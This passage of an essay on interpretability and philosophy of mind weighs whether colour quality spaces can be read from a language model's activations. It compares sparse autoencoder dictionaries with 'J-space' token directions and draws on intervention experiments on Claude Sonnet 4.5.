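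A network's answers couldn't confirm that prediction. An investigator could alter the early layers so that no input produces the activations for turquoise, then insert the old activation for red. If the later layers and their other inputs stayed the same, the outputs would have to as well. So even if the stronger version is true, this experiment can't show which similarities matter.

Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, argue that looking at sensory activity alone is a mistake. Researchers learn about the structure of experience from people's reports. If that structure matches a structure in the brain, the brain structure must influence the reports in a way that preserves it, or the reports would be no guide to either. They propose four criteria:

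- **Sensitivity:** changing the structure affects later processing. The physical position of a neuron fails, because moving the neuron while keeping its connections changes nothing.
- **Organisation:** similar states have similar effects. A lantern whose brightness indicates the size of an army meets this criterion. A code in which one lantern means "by land" and two mean "by sea" doesn't.
- **Exploitation:** later processes use the relations between states. Fewer waggles in a honeybee's dance mean nearer nectar, but bees respond to each dance separately and don't compare dances to work out how far apart two sources are.
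- **Contextualisation:** the surrounding processing determines what the structure is about. The same two-dimensional space could represent colour, with red–green and blue–yellow axes, or emotion, with axes for pleasantness and arousal.

Their argument is about which brain structures experiments could link to experience. It doesn't prove that structures with no influence on reports have no influence on experience, and a localist could insist that some of them do influence it. But a quality space based on discriminations or reports could never provide evidence of that influence.

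### Whether the network uses raw distances

Taken literally, sparse codes fail the sensitivity criterion, because changing a number in a code on the investigator's computer has no effect on the network. To change the network's behavior, the investigator has to add the matching decoder direction to the activation, so the criterion applies to the direction.

Raw activations do better here because later layers receive them as input. They can still fail the exploitation criterion. Paßler and Doerig describe a brain area in which similar colours produce overlapping patterns of activity, but the next stage keeps only the strongest signal, so orange becomes as different from red as it is from blue. A researcher could recover the whole colour circle from the area's activity, though the brain would make no use of it.

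The same could happen in a network that represents hue on a circle of radius 1, if later layers keep only the strongest of six colour names. Two hues five degrees apart have activations 0.09 apart, while opposite hues are 2 apart. The two close hues have identical effects if they share a name, but their effects differ as much as those of opposite hues if they don't. A dictionary with six separate latents, which loses the order of the hues, would then describe what the network uses better than the raw distances would.

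Networks do sometimes compare activations directly. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention determines how much information passes from one word to another. Leaving aside normalisation and adjustments for word position, an attention head scores two activations by computing

yᵢᵀMyⱼ

where M is the product of two learned matrices and differs from head to head. The raw inner product is the special case in which M is the identity matrix, and there is no general reason for training to produce that. Let red be (1, 0) and orange (0.8, 0.6). Their raw inner product is 0.8, but a head that uses only the second coordinate gives them a score of 0. M can also be asymmetric, so that red matches orange more strongly than orange matches red.

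Treating every coordinate equally is therefore also the investigator's choice, even though the activations belong to the network. A close match with human colour space isn't enough to justify this choice. Colour patterns in the visual area V4 match the colour circle better than those in V1, but Paßler and Doerig point out that several areas match to some degree, and the best match needn't be the one the brain uses. Cacioli's experiments on numbers raise the same worry about layers, since the tidiest arrangement appeared in layers where interventions had little effect.

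### Directions fixed by the model's outputs

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic derive a set of directions from a language model's own outputs, one for each token in the model's vocabulary.

1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.
2. At each position, calculate how a small change in every coordinate of one layer's activation would change the activations at or near the end of the model, both at that position and at later ones.
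3. Average these effects over positions and passages to get a matrix, J̄.
4. Multiply J̄ by W, the matrix that turns final activations into a score for every token. Each row of WJ̄ is the direction for one token.

Moving an activation slightly along the direction for "red" tends to make the model more likely to output "red", immediately or later in the text. The average across contexts leaves out effects that depend on context. A change that raises the score for "red" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest contributes nothing to the average.

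The researchers then approximate an activation as a sum of at most k of these directions, each multiplied by a nonnegative coefficient. The J-space is the set of all such sums. It isn't a subspace, because the sum of two of its points can require more than k directions. The coefficients form a sparse code that doesn't require training a dictionary.

| Choice | Sparse autoencoder | J-space |
|---|---|---|
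| Number of directions | Investigator | Model's vocabulary |
| Random starting weights | Change the latents | None |
| Names of directions | Investigator, after training | Tokens |
| Layer and sample of text | Investigator | Investigator |
| Number active at once | Investigator | Investigator, through k |
| Similarity measure | Investigator | Investigator |

The J-space therefore removes the two choices that cause the most trouble for dictionaries, size and random seed. The vocabulary isn't entirely the network's own, because engineers decide before training how to divide text into tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call k, the number of directions used, "somewhat arbitrary" and usually set it to 25 or less, because about 25 directions improved the approximation more than random ones did.

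They also had to choose where the measured effects end, whether to include changes in attention or effects on later words, and whether to take a mean or a median. The results were fairly consistent across these variants, and even ten passages were enough to beat two older methods. The tests measured how well the directions revealed and altered a model's intermediate steps, but they didn't compare similarity matrices, so the stability of a quality space built this way remains untested.

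### What the model does with these directions

The causal evidence for the J-space is better than for most dictionaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" when prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along "spider" with one along "ant", the model answered "6", although neither word appeared in the prompt.

They also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activation. For 90 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, they found the model's representation of that step without using the J-space, then split it into a J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part for the matching part of another concept changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when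 they stopped the change from re-entering the J-space in later layers. The same experiment would be a good test of realism about a dictionary's colour latents.

A single direction can also serve several later computations. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Across sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials. It nearly always worked for countries and never for numbers, so either the model handles small numbers differently or the number tokens don't match the directions it uses.

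But the J-space doesn't cover everything a model discriminates. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. It still continued the passage in Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. So only some of the model's uses of information about the language depend on the J-space. Rosenthal's quality space includes discriminations that a perceiver can't report, so a space built from the J-space alone would omit some of them.

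### A colour space made of words

Because the directions come from words, they cause further problems for a colour space. A colour whose name takes several tokens has no direction of its own. Gurnee and colleagues developed extensions for longer names, but these bring back choices about vocabulary or require training more models. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, notes that spelling variants and translations also make the set redundant. If one patch activates only "red" and another activates only "rouge", their codes have a cosine of 0, even though both words name the same colour.

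One could avoid the sparse code by comparing the scores for all tokens, using the distance

‖WJ̄(yᵢ − yⱼ)‖

This measure needs no k and weights each difference by its average effect on the model's possible outputs. Redundancy still distorts it. If "red" has four variants with identical directions, a difference in redness counts twice as much as it would with one.

The scores may preserve resemblance better than the sparse code does. After the model read the single word "shark", the highest-scoring tokens included "whale", "fish" and "ocean", so two related inputs could share many high-scoring tokens. The sparse code tends to drop such near-duplicates, because once it includes one token, a similar one adds little. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suspect that reading the contents as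 tokens inflates the count of 25, since several tokens may describe one object. Gurnee and colleagues found that only one or two words from a list of unrelated words were present at a single layer.

It is also unclear whether the J-space would represent hue smoothly. A shade between red and orange could activate both words in varying amounts. But when the researchers blended the input vectors for two country names, only activations in early layers followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, activations switched sharply from one country to the other. If colours behaved the same way, the in-between shades would disappear. Countries may be a poor guide, since nothing lies halfway between France and China as orange does between red and yellow. An investigator would have to repeat the experiment with colours.

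Ordinary dictionaries may capture some of what single words miss. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next layer's neurons amplify different directions. In the middle layers, the neurons amplified token directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Sparse autoencoder latents closely tied to a few tokens were also strongly amplified, and in some layers the top 1 percent were amplified more than the token directions. The researchers suggest that these latents may lie closer to the directions the model uses, since they needn't correspond to single tokens.

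The half of the latents least tied to particular tokens scored about the same on amplification as random directions. So did the output directions of the model's own neurons, which are certainly part of the network. Low amplification therefore isn't enough to show that the network doesn't use a latent, which weakens the evidence this result seems to give against realism about whole dictionaries. An investigator could use amplification to choose which colour latents to test first, then intervene on each one to see whether the model's answers about colour change.
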